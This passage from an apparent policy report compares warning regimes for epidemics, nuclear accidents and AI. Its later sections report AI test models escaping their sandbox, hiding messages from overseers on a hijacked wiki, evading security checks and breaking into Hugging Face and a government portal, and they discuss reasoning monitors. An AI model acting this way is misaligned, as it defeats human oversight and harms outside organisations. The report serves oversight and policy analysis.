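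Uganda received the same alarm on the same day and had detected no new cases since 16 July. It also postponed Martyrs' Day, a celebration that can draw two million people. Uganda had far fewer cases and no war in the affected area, so the contrast with Congo is weak evidence about the alarm itself. But it fits what happened in 2014 and 2020, when alarms were most useful to governments that could act on them and chose to. In Congo, the WHO had released $500,000 from its emergency fund two days before the alarm and added $3.4 million within days of it, little money for an epidemic of that scale.

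### What has changed since COVID-19

Member states amended the rules in June 2024, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. The most visible change is a new and higher level, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an outbreak must already be a public health emergency of international concern and must meet four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
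- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action, involving whole governments and societies.

Critics of the single alert level had asked for a lower one. The United States proposed an intermediate alert in 2022, but the final text does not include one. The words "at high risk" let a Director-General use the new top level before the worst has happened, and they would probably have covered COVID-19 in early February 2020. In May 2026 Tedros decided that the Ebola epidemic did not meet the criteria for the new level.

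The new level, a pandemic emergency, does not yet trigger many duties of its own. Most duties under the amended rules apply to any public health emergency of international concern. For example, the WHO must help countries get fair access to vaccines and treatments and tell them which schemes can supply these products. The main duties specific to a pandemic emergency are in a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, under which participating manufacturers would offer the WHO a fifth of their vaccines, medicines and tests as they produce them.

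The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but countries cannot sign it until governments finish an annex on how they share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they receive in return. Governments missed their target of May 2026, and in WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) they promised to finish by May 2027. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September governments were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and what a government must do when it detects one. Some delegations saw no reason to rush. Once the annex is finished, sixty countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

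Some governments have also opted out of parts of the system. A state can reject amendments to the health rules and remain bound by the old text. The United States and Italy both rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025. The American government said the amendments threatened national sovereignty, although a year earlier, under President Biden, the State Department had said they fully respected it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* notes that a set of amendments from 2022 also does not apply to the states that rejected it, so different versions of the rules are now in force at once.

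The United States also left the WHO in January 2026. President Trump had ordered the withdrawal a year earlier, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19 among other reasons. The WHO lost its largest government funder and the expertise of American public health agencies. A warning channel that depends on its members' goodwill can lose one of its most important members partly because of a single disputed alarm.

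Health agencies have also begun to measure how long the steps before the alarm take. In 2021, former CDC director Thomas Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to identify an outbreak. It counts from when the outbreak emerges, so it includes delays that a count from the first report to the WHO would miss. Ebola spread in West Africa for about three months before anyone identified it. The earliest known COVID-19 patients fell ill in early December 2019, about three weeks before doctors in Wuhan reported the cluster.

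The target is voluntary, and countries usually work out their own times afterwards, so they have some room to choose a flattering start date. Meeting the target also depends on laboratories. In May 2026 the first samples that the WHO and Congolese teams collected tested negative for Ebola, and the national laboratory in Kinshasa did not confirm the virus until 14 May, nine days after the first signal and three days before the alarm.

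## Chernobyl 1986 and the duty to notify neighbours of nuclear accidents

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and Swedish technicians detected the fallout before the Soviet government admitted to an accident. A government may be able to hide a disease outbreak while the patients stay inside its borders, but it cannot stop fallout from crossing them. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a treaty that obliges states to warn their neighbours of nuclear accidents.

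### The first 68 hours

The reactor exploded at about 1.20 a.m. Moscow time (two hours ahead of Sweden) on Saturday, 26 April. The first deputy power minister, Makukhin, informed the Communist Party leadership the same day in an urgent secret report, *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986).

| Hours after the explosion | Moscow time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 April, about 1.20 a.m. | Reactor 4 explodes |
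| 36 | 27 April, early afternoon | Authorities evacuate Pripyat, the nearest town |
| 23–47 | 27 April | The cloud reaches Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania |
| 56 | 28 April, about 9 a.m. | Monitors at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detect radioactivity on arriving workers |
| 60 | 28 April, 1 p.m. | Forsmark evacuates its staff |
| 68 | 28 April, 9 p.m. | Soviet television reads out a four-sentence statement |

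Since nobody had told Sweden of an accident, Forsmark's managers assumed that one of their own reactors was leaking. According to a log published by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear archive, they sent about 700 people away, prepared to shut down a reactor and put two oil-fired power stations on standby. At midday Swedish time, the nuclear inspectorate gave five employees an hour to find the cause. They learned by telephone, according to one account in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, that other Swedish plants were contaminated too, and concluded that an easterly wind had carried the radioactivity from abroad.

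A Swedish diplomat in Moscow then telephoned three Soviet agencies, and all three said they had no explanation, as Schmemann reported in *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. They may not have been lying, because the head of the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, on the same day that only a small circle of people knew (CPSU Politburo, 1986).

The Politburo agreed at that meeting to publish a statement. Gorbachev wanted no delay, and Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said that "the Americans will notice" the explosion and the cloud. Malani and Laxminarayan's model of outbreak reporting predicts openness when exposure is this likely. No speaker mentioned Sweden, so it is unclear whether the alarm at Forsmark influenced the decision. No one proposed warning the countries in the cloud's path. The closest anyone came was when Andrei Gromyko suggested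 giving special information to friendly states that bought Soviet reactors.

### What the Convention requires

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, at a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. In the text reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a state must notify others when an accident meets three conditions:

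- It involves a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste site or another listed activity under the state's control.
- Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
- The release has crossed or may cross a border, and could matter for radiological safety in another state.

The third condition has no numerical threshold, and the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it is met. An accident whose effects stay inside one country does not count, however many people it harms there. A near miss in which no release was likely does not count either.

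The listed activities cover reactors "wherever located", including those on submarines, but not nuclear weapons. For accidents outside the list, states "may notify". The five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would also report accidents with weapons, but this was a statement of intent, not a treaty duty.

The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any countries the release may affect, telling them what happened, when and where. It can contact those countries directly or through the IAEA, which must pass the notice on to its members and other affected states. Every party names a contact point available at all hours, so foreign diplomats know whom to call. The state must also promptly send more detailed data. The table compares the required data with the Soviet statement of 28 April.

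| Data the Convention requires, if available | Soviet statement |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | The place, and damage to a reactor, but no time |
| Facility involved | Yes |
| Cause and likely development | No |
| Type, amount and height of the release | No |
| Current and forecast weather | No |
| Results of radiation monitoring | No |
| Protective measures outside the plant | Unspecified "aid", with no mention of the evacuation |
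| Predicted behaviour of the release | No |

The Politburo had heard much of the missing information that day, including radiation readings, a suspected hydrogen explosion and the evacuation of 40,000 people. Some of it was misleading. The chief of the general staff said the cloud was moving south and west, although it had already reached Vilnius, to the north-west. An honest first notice could therefore have misinformed Sweden about the cloud's path, which is a good reason for the Convention to require states to send updates.

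The Convention is weak when a state does not report an accident. It requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. It also gives the IAEA no power to inspect a state that has not reported or, as the WHO can for a suspected outbreak, to demand an answer within a day. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of both when it joins. In February 1988, rumours of a new Soviet accident spread through Europe, and the IAEA could reply only that it had received no report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Jittery at Rumors of Soviet Nuclear Accident*. No accident came to light, but the IAEA could have given the same answer if one had happened and the Soviet government had not reported it.

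At the same session, governments adopted a companion treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Under it a state can ask others for experts, equipment or medical care, directly or through the IAEA, and each state asked must promptly say whether it can help. A government that reports an accident may therefore get help in return.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), introduced in 1990, grades events from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated 7, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States is rated 5. The rating is meant to inform the public and does not determine whether a state must notify anyone.

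### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five, an informal exchange among laboratories in 22 countries, that it had found ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, in the air. Laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported the same later that day. The levels were harmless, but Europe's air had not contained measurable ruthenium-106 since Chernobyl. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) pooled more than 1,100 air measurements to work out where the ruthenium came from.

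They first ruled out other sources. A reactor accident would have released many other radioactive substances, and the filters held none. The radioactive sources doctors use to treat eye tumours typically contain less than 10 million becquerels (a becquerel is one decay per second), so releasing 250 trillion would have meant melting at least 25 million of them at once. Russian officials suggested that a satellite had burned up on re-entry, but that should have left more ruthenium at high altitude, and mountain stations measured much less than nearby stations lower down. Space agencies reported no missing satellite.

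They then traced the cloud backwards. Dozens of stations in Romania sampled the air over periods of hours, and their readings showed a front about 600 km wide moving west from 29 September. A cloud spreads that wide only after travelling a long way, so the source lay well to the east. Weather models placed the air over the southern Urals, near the Mayak reprocessing plant, on 25 or 26 September.

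The age of the material can be estimated from two forms of ruthenium. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of 39 days and ruthenium-106 one of 372 days, so the ratio of the first to the second halves about every 44 days. The measured ratio was about 0.00027. If it was near 2 when the fuel left its reactor, it had halved about 13 times, which takes some 560 days. This is within Masson and colleagues' range of 530 to 590 days. Reprocessing plants normally wait at least four years before handling used fuel, but Mayak had an order for a very strong cerium source for an Italian physics experiment, which would have been much easier to make from recently used fuel. This evidence is circumstantial, and Masson and colleagues call Mayak only a likely candidate.

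Russia denied that Mayak was responsible. According to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, argued that a leak of 250 trillion becquerels would have set off the plant's alarms, that tests on 250 employees had found no excess exposure, and that the cerium work used material with almost no ruthenium. Rosatom had also argued in a statement that Romania, some 3,000 km away, had recorded extremely high levels. Masson and colleagues answer that point convincingly. Most laboratories ran each filter for a week, drawing in days of clean air along with the cloud, while Romania's short samples caught the peak. After they adjusted all the readings to the same seven-day period, Romania no longer stood out.

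The evidence inside the plant is harder to weigh because outsiders could not check it. European regulators asked for permission to take measurements on the site and got no positive answer, according to *2017*, a statement by their joint group, ENSREG. Russia invited foreign experts to join a commission of inquiry, which met twice in 2018. A French participant told Physics Today, for *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019), that the foreign members agreed the source was probably in the Mayak region but the Russian members dissented. The commission reached no joint conclusion. In January 2025, Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues noted in *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release* that nobody had yet officially declared the release. Of the seven earlier reconstructions they list, five name Mayak, one gives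 an area that includes it, and one gives no location. The case for a release from the southern Urals is therefore strong, but attributing it to Mayak relies partly on the plant being the region's only nuclear facility.

Russia denied that there had been an accident, so it never needed to argue that the Convention did not require a notice. It could have argued this even if the ruthenium did come from Mayak, because the duty covers only releases that could matter for another state's safety. The cloud crossed borders, but its highest recorded level in Europe threatened nobody's health.

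### What detection achieved

European laboratories worked out within a day that there had been a large release, without any help from the country that should have sent the warning. By 10 November, 39 days after Milan's message, France's radiation protection institute had placed the origin between the Volga and the Urals (Dalton, *Ruthenium-106 In Atmosphere Originated In Urals Region, Confirms France's IRSN*, 2017). The informal network was faster than official channels. National authorities published their first notices two days after Milan's message, and the IAEA asked 43 countries for data and possible sources five days after it. None of those countries declared an accident or knew of a source.

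The measurements came too late to serve as a warning, though. The ruthenium probably escaped around 26 September, six days before the message from Milan, and it had already left eastern Romania by 1 October. If it had been dangerous, people there would have breathed it before anyone told them to stay indoors, and people near the source would have been exposed even earlier.

The laboratories also could not determine what had gone wrong, so other reprocessing plants learned nothing that might prevent a repeat. The French participant in the commission thought the release would probably rate 4 or 5 on INES, but the IAEA gives no rating until a state reports an event. Detection from abroad also put less pressure on Russia in 2017 than on the Soviet government in 1986, which had to explain a burning reactor and an evacuated town. Russia could deny responsibility for a harmless cloud with few consequences.

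### A nuclear-style incident regime for AI

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a paper from the AI safety group Apollo Research, proposes rules for AI modelled on American domestic rules for nuclear power, aviation and biological laboratories, not on the 1986 Convention. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk, such as helping attackers break into a power grid. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the company would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate containment, examine the model and its logs, and order every relevant company to fix the same weakness.

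This trigger improves on the Convention's by including near misses. American nuclear plants already report these. In 2024 one reported that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. The trigger's flaw, as Ortega acknowledges, is that a company that claims less has less to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims.

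The proposal covers only models that a company has released to the public, so it would miss a model's escape during testing. Reports would go to the company's own government, and the proposal has no provision for telling other countries.

A bigger difficulty is how anyone would learn of an incident. The 24 hours start when the company discovers it, and Ortega leaves open how hard companies should have to look. In the paper's worked example, a company finds that its model was used to write deceptive emails to electricity workers, and reports this six hours later. The example does not cover a company that never looks, or one that looks and keeps quiet. American nuclear regulation relies on inspectors as well as honest reporting. After Three Mile Island, the regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. Ortega mentions them but does not propose an equivalent for AI companies.

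After a nuclear accident, wind can also carry evidence abroad, as it did from the Urals to Milan regardless of what Rosatom said. Most AI incidents leave no such trace. If a model evades its controls inside a company's own network, or shows in a private test that it can design a weapon, a foreign government has nothing to measure. Even when the effects cross a border, they carry no equivalent of the isotope ratio. Malicious code may look the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and several models could have written it.

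### Partial substitutes for a radiation monitor

Three groups of outsiders can supply some of the missing evidence, though each sees only part of what happened.

An attack victim's logs record when the intruder entered, which passwords it used and how quickly it worked. Thousands of actions an hour suggest automation, but logs rarely identify the model, as Hugging Face found, because an attacker can work through rented or stolen computers. Only the company that runs the model can match the victim's logs against its own records.

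Outside researchers can test any model they can download or use through a public service, and they can publish their findings without asking a government. This makes them useful for finding dangerous abilities in released models, including open-weight ones, whose makers may no longer be monitoring them. They cannot test a model that a company has not released.

Security firms come closest to the Ring of Five because they watch many clients' networks and can notice the same unusual technique in several countries. However, they see only their clients' systems, and contracts may stop them from sharing findings. Firms that sell protection against AI attacks also have a reason to exaggerate them. Government cybersecurity agencies could reduce some of these problems by comparing reports from competing firms.

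In a footnote, Ortega adds a reporting route for consumers and for developers who build products on a company's model. They might notice misuse that the company had missed but, like the other outsiders, only after release. Before release, a warning has to come from the company itself, an employee willing to speak, or inspectors with access to the tests.

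## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the laws on reporting AI incidents

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later published a dated account of what its staff had noticed, so outsiders can trace events from the first sign to the public alert. For most of that time, only OpenAI's own employees could have raised the alarm, and no law clearly required them to.

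### Fifty-six days from first sign to public alert

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date | Event | Days since the row above | Days since the first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees models reaching the internet against the rules of their tests | – | 0 |
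| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | 32 | 32 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident | 8 | 40 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 2 | 42 |
| 11 July | Models break into Hugging Face | 4 | 46 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose model did it | 5 | 51 |
| 19 July | A second monitoring alert prompts OpenAI to investigate | 3 | 54 |
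| 20 July | OpenAI makes the link and tells Hugging Face | 1 | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 1 | 56 |

The models entered Hugging Face's systems 46 days after the first sign and 14 days after the first automatic alert. Hugging Face was much faster. Within five days it had detected the intrusion itself, contained it, informed law enforcement and announced it publicly, according to *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer. OpenAI took another four days to recognise that the models were its own.

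OpenAI's staff noticed a problem three times before the breach. In late May a team saw models going online and leaving messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them offline and apart. On 27 June the staff on call traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that models had taken control of an internal system. They closed the weaknesses they knew of, reported them to the software's maker, and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July the models were back on the internet.

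Of the six steps that a warning passes through, this one failed at judgement, after the danger had been detected. Guangdong's report to Beijing in November 2002 stalled in much the same way. OpenAI's case was simpler in one respect, because the company could have ended the danger itself by stopping the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the models' message board or understand how significant the messages were. People who each knew part of what had happened had not combined their information.

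It is fair to make some allowance for hindsight, because nobody had seen test models attack another company before, and a model that finds a way onto the internet can look like an ordinary fault in a research system. That excuse is weaker for 5 July, when responders had evidence of a serious compromise. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations partly by luck. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen passwords that its investigation had found. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same event.

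### Whether better monitoring would have caught it

Developers increasingly supervise models by reading the reasoning that the models write out as they work. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, Küsters doubts that this would have helped. Some of the models had written that their actions were probably not allowed, but millions of test runs are bound to contain suspicious remarks, and staff cannot investigate every one. Küsters concludes that such records are better for explaining an incident afterwards than for raising an alarm.

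OpenAI's evidence is more hopeful. After the breach, the company ran the automatic reviewer from its public products on some of the test runs involved and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. However, OpenAI chose runs it knew to be bad, so the exercise cannot show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in ordinary testing.

Outsiders have examined only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July. That period begins after all three early signs and ends eight days before the public disclosure. Accounts of why the warnings failed therefore come almost entirely from OpenAI. The company had reasons to publish a flattering account, although the one it published is not especially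 flattering.

### Investigating with a Chinese model

Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use an AI model to analyse thousands of the intruder's commands. The leading commercial services refused, because their safeguards cannot distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The investigators instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). They ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, so the analysis sent no stolen passwords outside the company.

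Hugging Face reported the problem to the American providers and did not present it as an argument against safeguards. According to HSF Kramer, it concluded that companies should arrange access to a capable, vetted model before an incident. The same applies to any body that verifies reports about AI. If its investigators must ask a developer for an exemption from safeguards during an emergency, verification will be slow and may depend on the company under investigation.

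### Other escapes

OpenAI's disclosure led other developers to check their own tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*, and on 30 July published an account of three incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. The blogger harmoniousdiscourse stresses in *The Courtesy Regime* that OpenAI's disclosure prompted this review. The review took at most nine days, so an earlier disclosure would probably have brought an earlier review. Within weeks, Meta reported a similar breach during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

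Other cases came to light more slowly. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

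The most important case for an international channel happened in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted government portal holding statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). By then it had known what had happened for about a month, and it sent the notice to a general public inbox. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay. The message also moved slowly after it arrived, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which cites emails and texts.

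OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records, so the harm was small. The company apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its investigation first. Health and nuclear officials learned long ago to share early findings, so their rules call for a quick first notice with details to follow.

### American state laws that mostly require harm first

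No federal law in the United States clearly requires a company to report that a model has escaped, but some states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours, but neither takes effect until the beginning of 2027.

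All three laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach and the losses were modest, so only the fourth category could apply.

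Under the fourth category, a developer must report a model that used deception to get around its controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the breach might meet any one of these conditions but doubt that it meets them all.

In July it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Constantin reports that METR and Redwood later found that the models had evaded automatic security checks at both companies and put less effort into avoiding people. This strengthens the case for deception, although a lawyer could still argue that evading a software filter is different from deceiving a developer.

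The condition about tests is disputed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena respond that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment and never planned an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception in question.

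The requirement of greater catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and halted work on the model responsible. After describing the incident that way, the company would struggle to argue that it revealed nothing new about the danger.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a company must decide that its model was deceptive and the risk catastrophic before it has to report, when the purpose of a report is to let officials investigate those questions. The report itself can be short. SB 53 requires the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The emergency office must review the reports it receives, but the reporting rules do not require it to warn anyone.

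State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that it was strong but that the work was unfinished. OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily, and a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

### Europe's duty and the models it covers

The EU's AI Act has a broader reporting duty. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity. According to The Next Web, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

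The Code's other terms resemble the best parts of the health and nuclear rules. A company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risk. It must also watch news reports, research papers and incident databases for problems with its models, and give outsiders a clear way to report them. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

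Lawyers disagree about whether any of this covered the Hugging Face breach, partly because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet placed on the market. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that it never meant to release, and Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) takes the opposite view of this breach but warns that future ones may not be reportable.

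There are two good arguments against applying the exemption. First, it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model inside another company's servers has plainly left the laboratory. Second, another model that took part in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, seems to have been on the market already, because OpenAI described only the other one as "pre-release". In MLex (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment.

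The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He is right about the practical effect, because the staff on call on 27 June had to decide within hours whether to stop a test, and a rule that a regulator will interpret months later could not have guided them.

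The other dispute is over what makes an incident serious. The Act's definition refers to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The breach may have caused none of these. The Commission's guidelines say that cybersecurity breaches count, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding.

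OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach anyway. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that the Office's enforcement unit had 36 people. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests covering, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

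Reporting still depends heavily on the company, as the German wiki case shows. OpenAI filed an incident report on the wiki, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reported "without undue delay". In another case, known as RubyGems, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI's own monitoring missed the wiki, so a deadline that started when the company discovered it could not have produced a prompt report. The Commission has opened confidential channels through which employees and users can report violations, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) describes. These channels could bring to light some of what a company misses or does not disclose.

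A separate European reporting duty, Article 73 of the AI Act, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the duty's first purpose. The duty would not have applied to a research model in a hacking test.

European law is stricter with victims. If an intruder reaches personal data, the organisation under attack must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. A second law, NIS2, requires organisations in important sectors to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. HSF Kramer explains that these duties apply whether the attacker is a person or a machine. A European hospital attacked by an escaped model could therefore have a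 day to warn the authorities, while the developer, who knows far more about the model, could argue that it had no duty to report to them.

### What faster deadlines would have changed

What starts the clock matters more than the length of the deadline. The table applies the three main deadlines to four dates on which a lawyer might say OpenAI had "discovered" an incident, and shows when each report would have been due relative to the break-in on 11 July. The table is hypothetical because none of the laws clearly counted the early signs as incidents, and two of the laws were not yet in force.

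| Clock starts on | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, first sign | 43 days before | 41 days before | 31 days before |
| 27 June, first alert | 11 days before | 9 days before | 1 day after |
| 5 July, security incident | 3 days before | 1 day before | 9 days after |
| 20 July, link to Hugging Face | 12 days after | 14 days after | 24 days after |

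The length of the deadline makes a difference only in the middle rows of the table. If the duty to report begins only when a model harms an outsider, the report comes 12 days too late even with the 72-hour deadline. California's longer deadline would have left a month to spare if the duty had begun with the first sign.

In June nobody knew that the models would go to Hugging Face, so an early report would not have named it as a target. But the report would probably have made a senior person at OpenAI sign an account of what was happening, and an official might have called to ask why the tests were still running. Either might have stopped the tests, but California's emergency office has few AI specialists, and European regulators could not fine anyone until August.

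### China's reporting rules

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. China's rules concentrate on content. Under measures from 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service must remove unlawful material, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. Synthetic media rules from the same year also require record-keeping and prompt reports to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

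The Future of Life Institute describes this as a system for policing information rather than catastrophic risk. A Chinese model that broke out of a test and entered a foreign company's servers without producing any unlawful content might not trigger it. Still, Chinese developers are already used to reporting to a named government office, unlike most American developers. Z.ai, the company behind GLM, told the institute that it keeps a 24-hour protocol and contact points with government agencies for particular dangers, such as biological and cyber threats. The arrangement it described does not extend to foreign governments.

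### Changes proposed since the breach

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for laws that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. He also wants the companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI did not support the original bill until the governor signed it.

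Its proposal is narrower than it sounds. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably Anthropic's three incidents, but probably not the German wiki, where the agents stole nothing. It is unclear whether it would cover the signs of May and June. The models had defeated only OpenAI's own controls by then, but the word "could" leaves room to include them. The proposal came in the last days of California's legislative session, and in late November Fischer and Presta still described the definition as narrow.

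Arnold and Llerena instead want companies to report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risk, including unexpected behaviour, security failures, and signs of advanced skill in areas such as hacking or biology. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. A regulator could revise the list as events become familiar. Companies could also send a brief notice during an emergency and the details afterwards.

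This would have caught the signs of May and June. But Arnold and Llerena suggest that events like the Hugging Face breach could be reported on a relaxed timetable, so that staff can concentrate on fixing the problem. That makes sense for a full report, but not for the first notice when a model has got out and the tests are still running.

The Frontier Model Forum's objection that wide duties flood officials with trivial reports also applies here. Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, which suggests that a duty to report every entry into an outsider's systems would produce very few reports. Models often try to cheat on tests, so a duty to report every attempt would produce a very large number. A workable rule would need to fall between the two, for instance by requiring a report when a model gets past a control that keeps it off the internet.

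Küsters wants the European Commission to explain how companies should report incidents that occur during testing, whether through the Code, new guidance or a dedicated mechanism. Küsters cites aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. In Washington, a bipartisan draft bill would require leading developers to disclose risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

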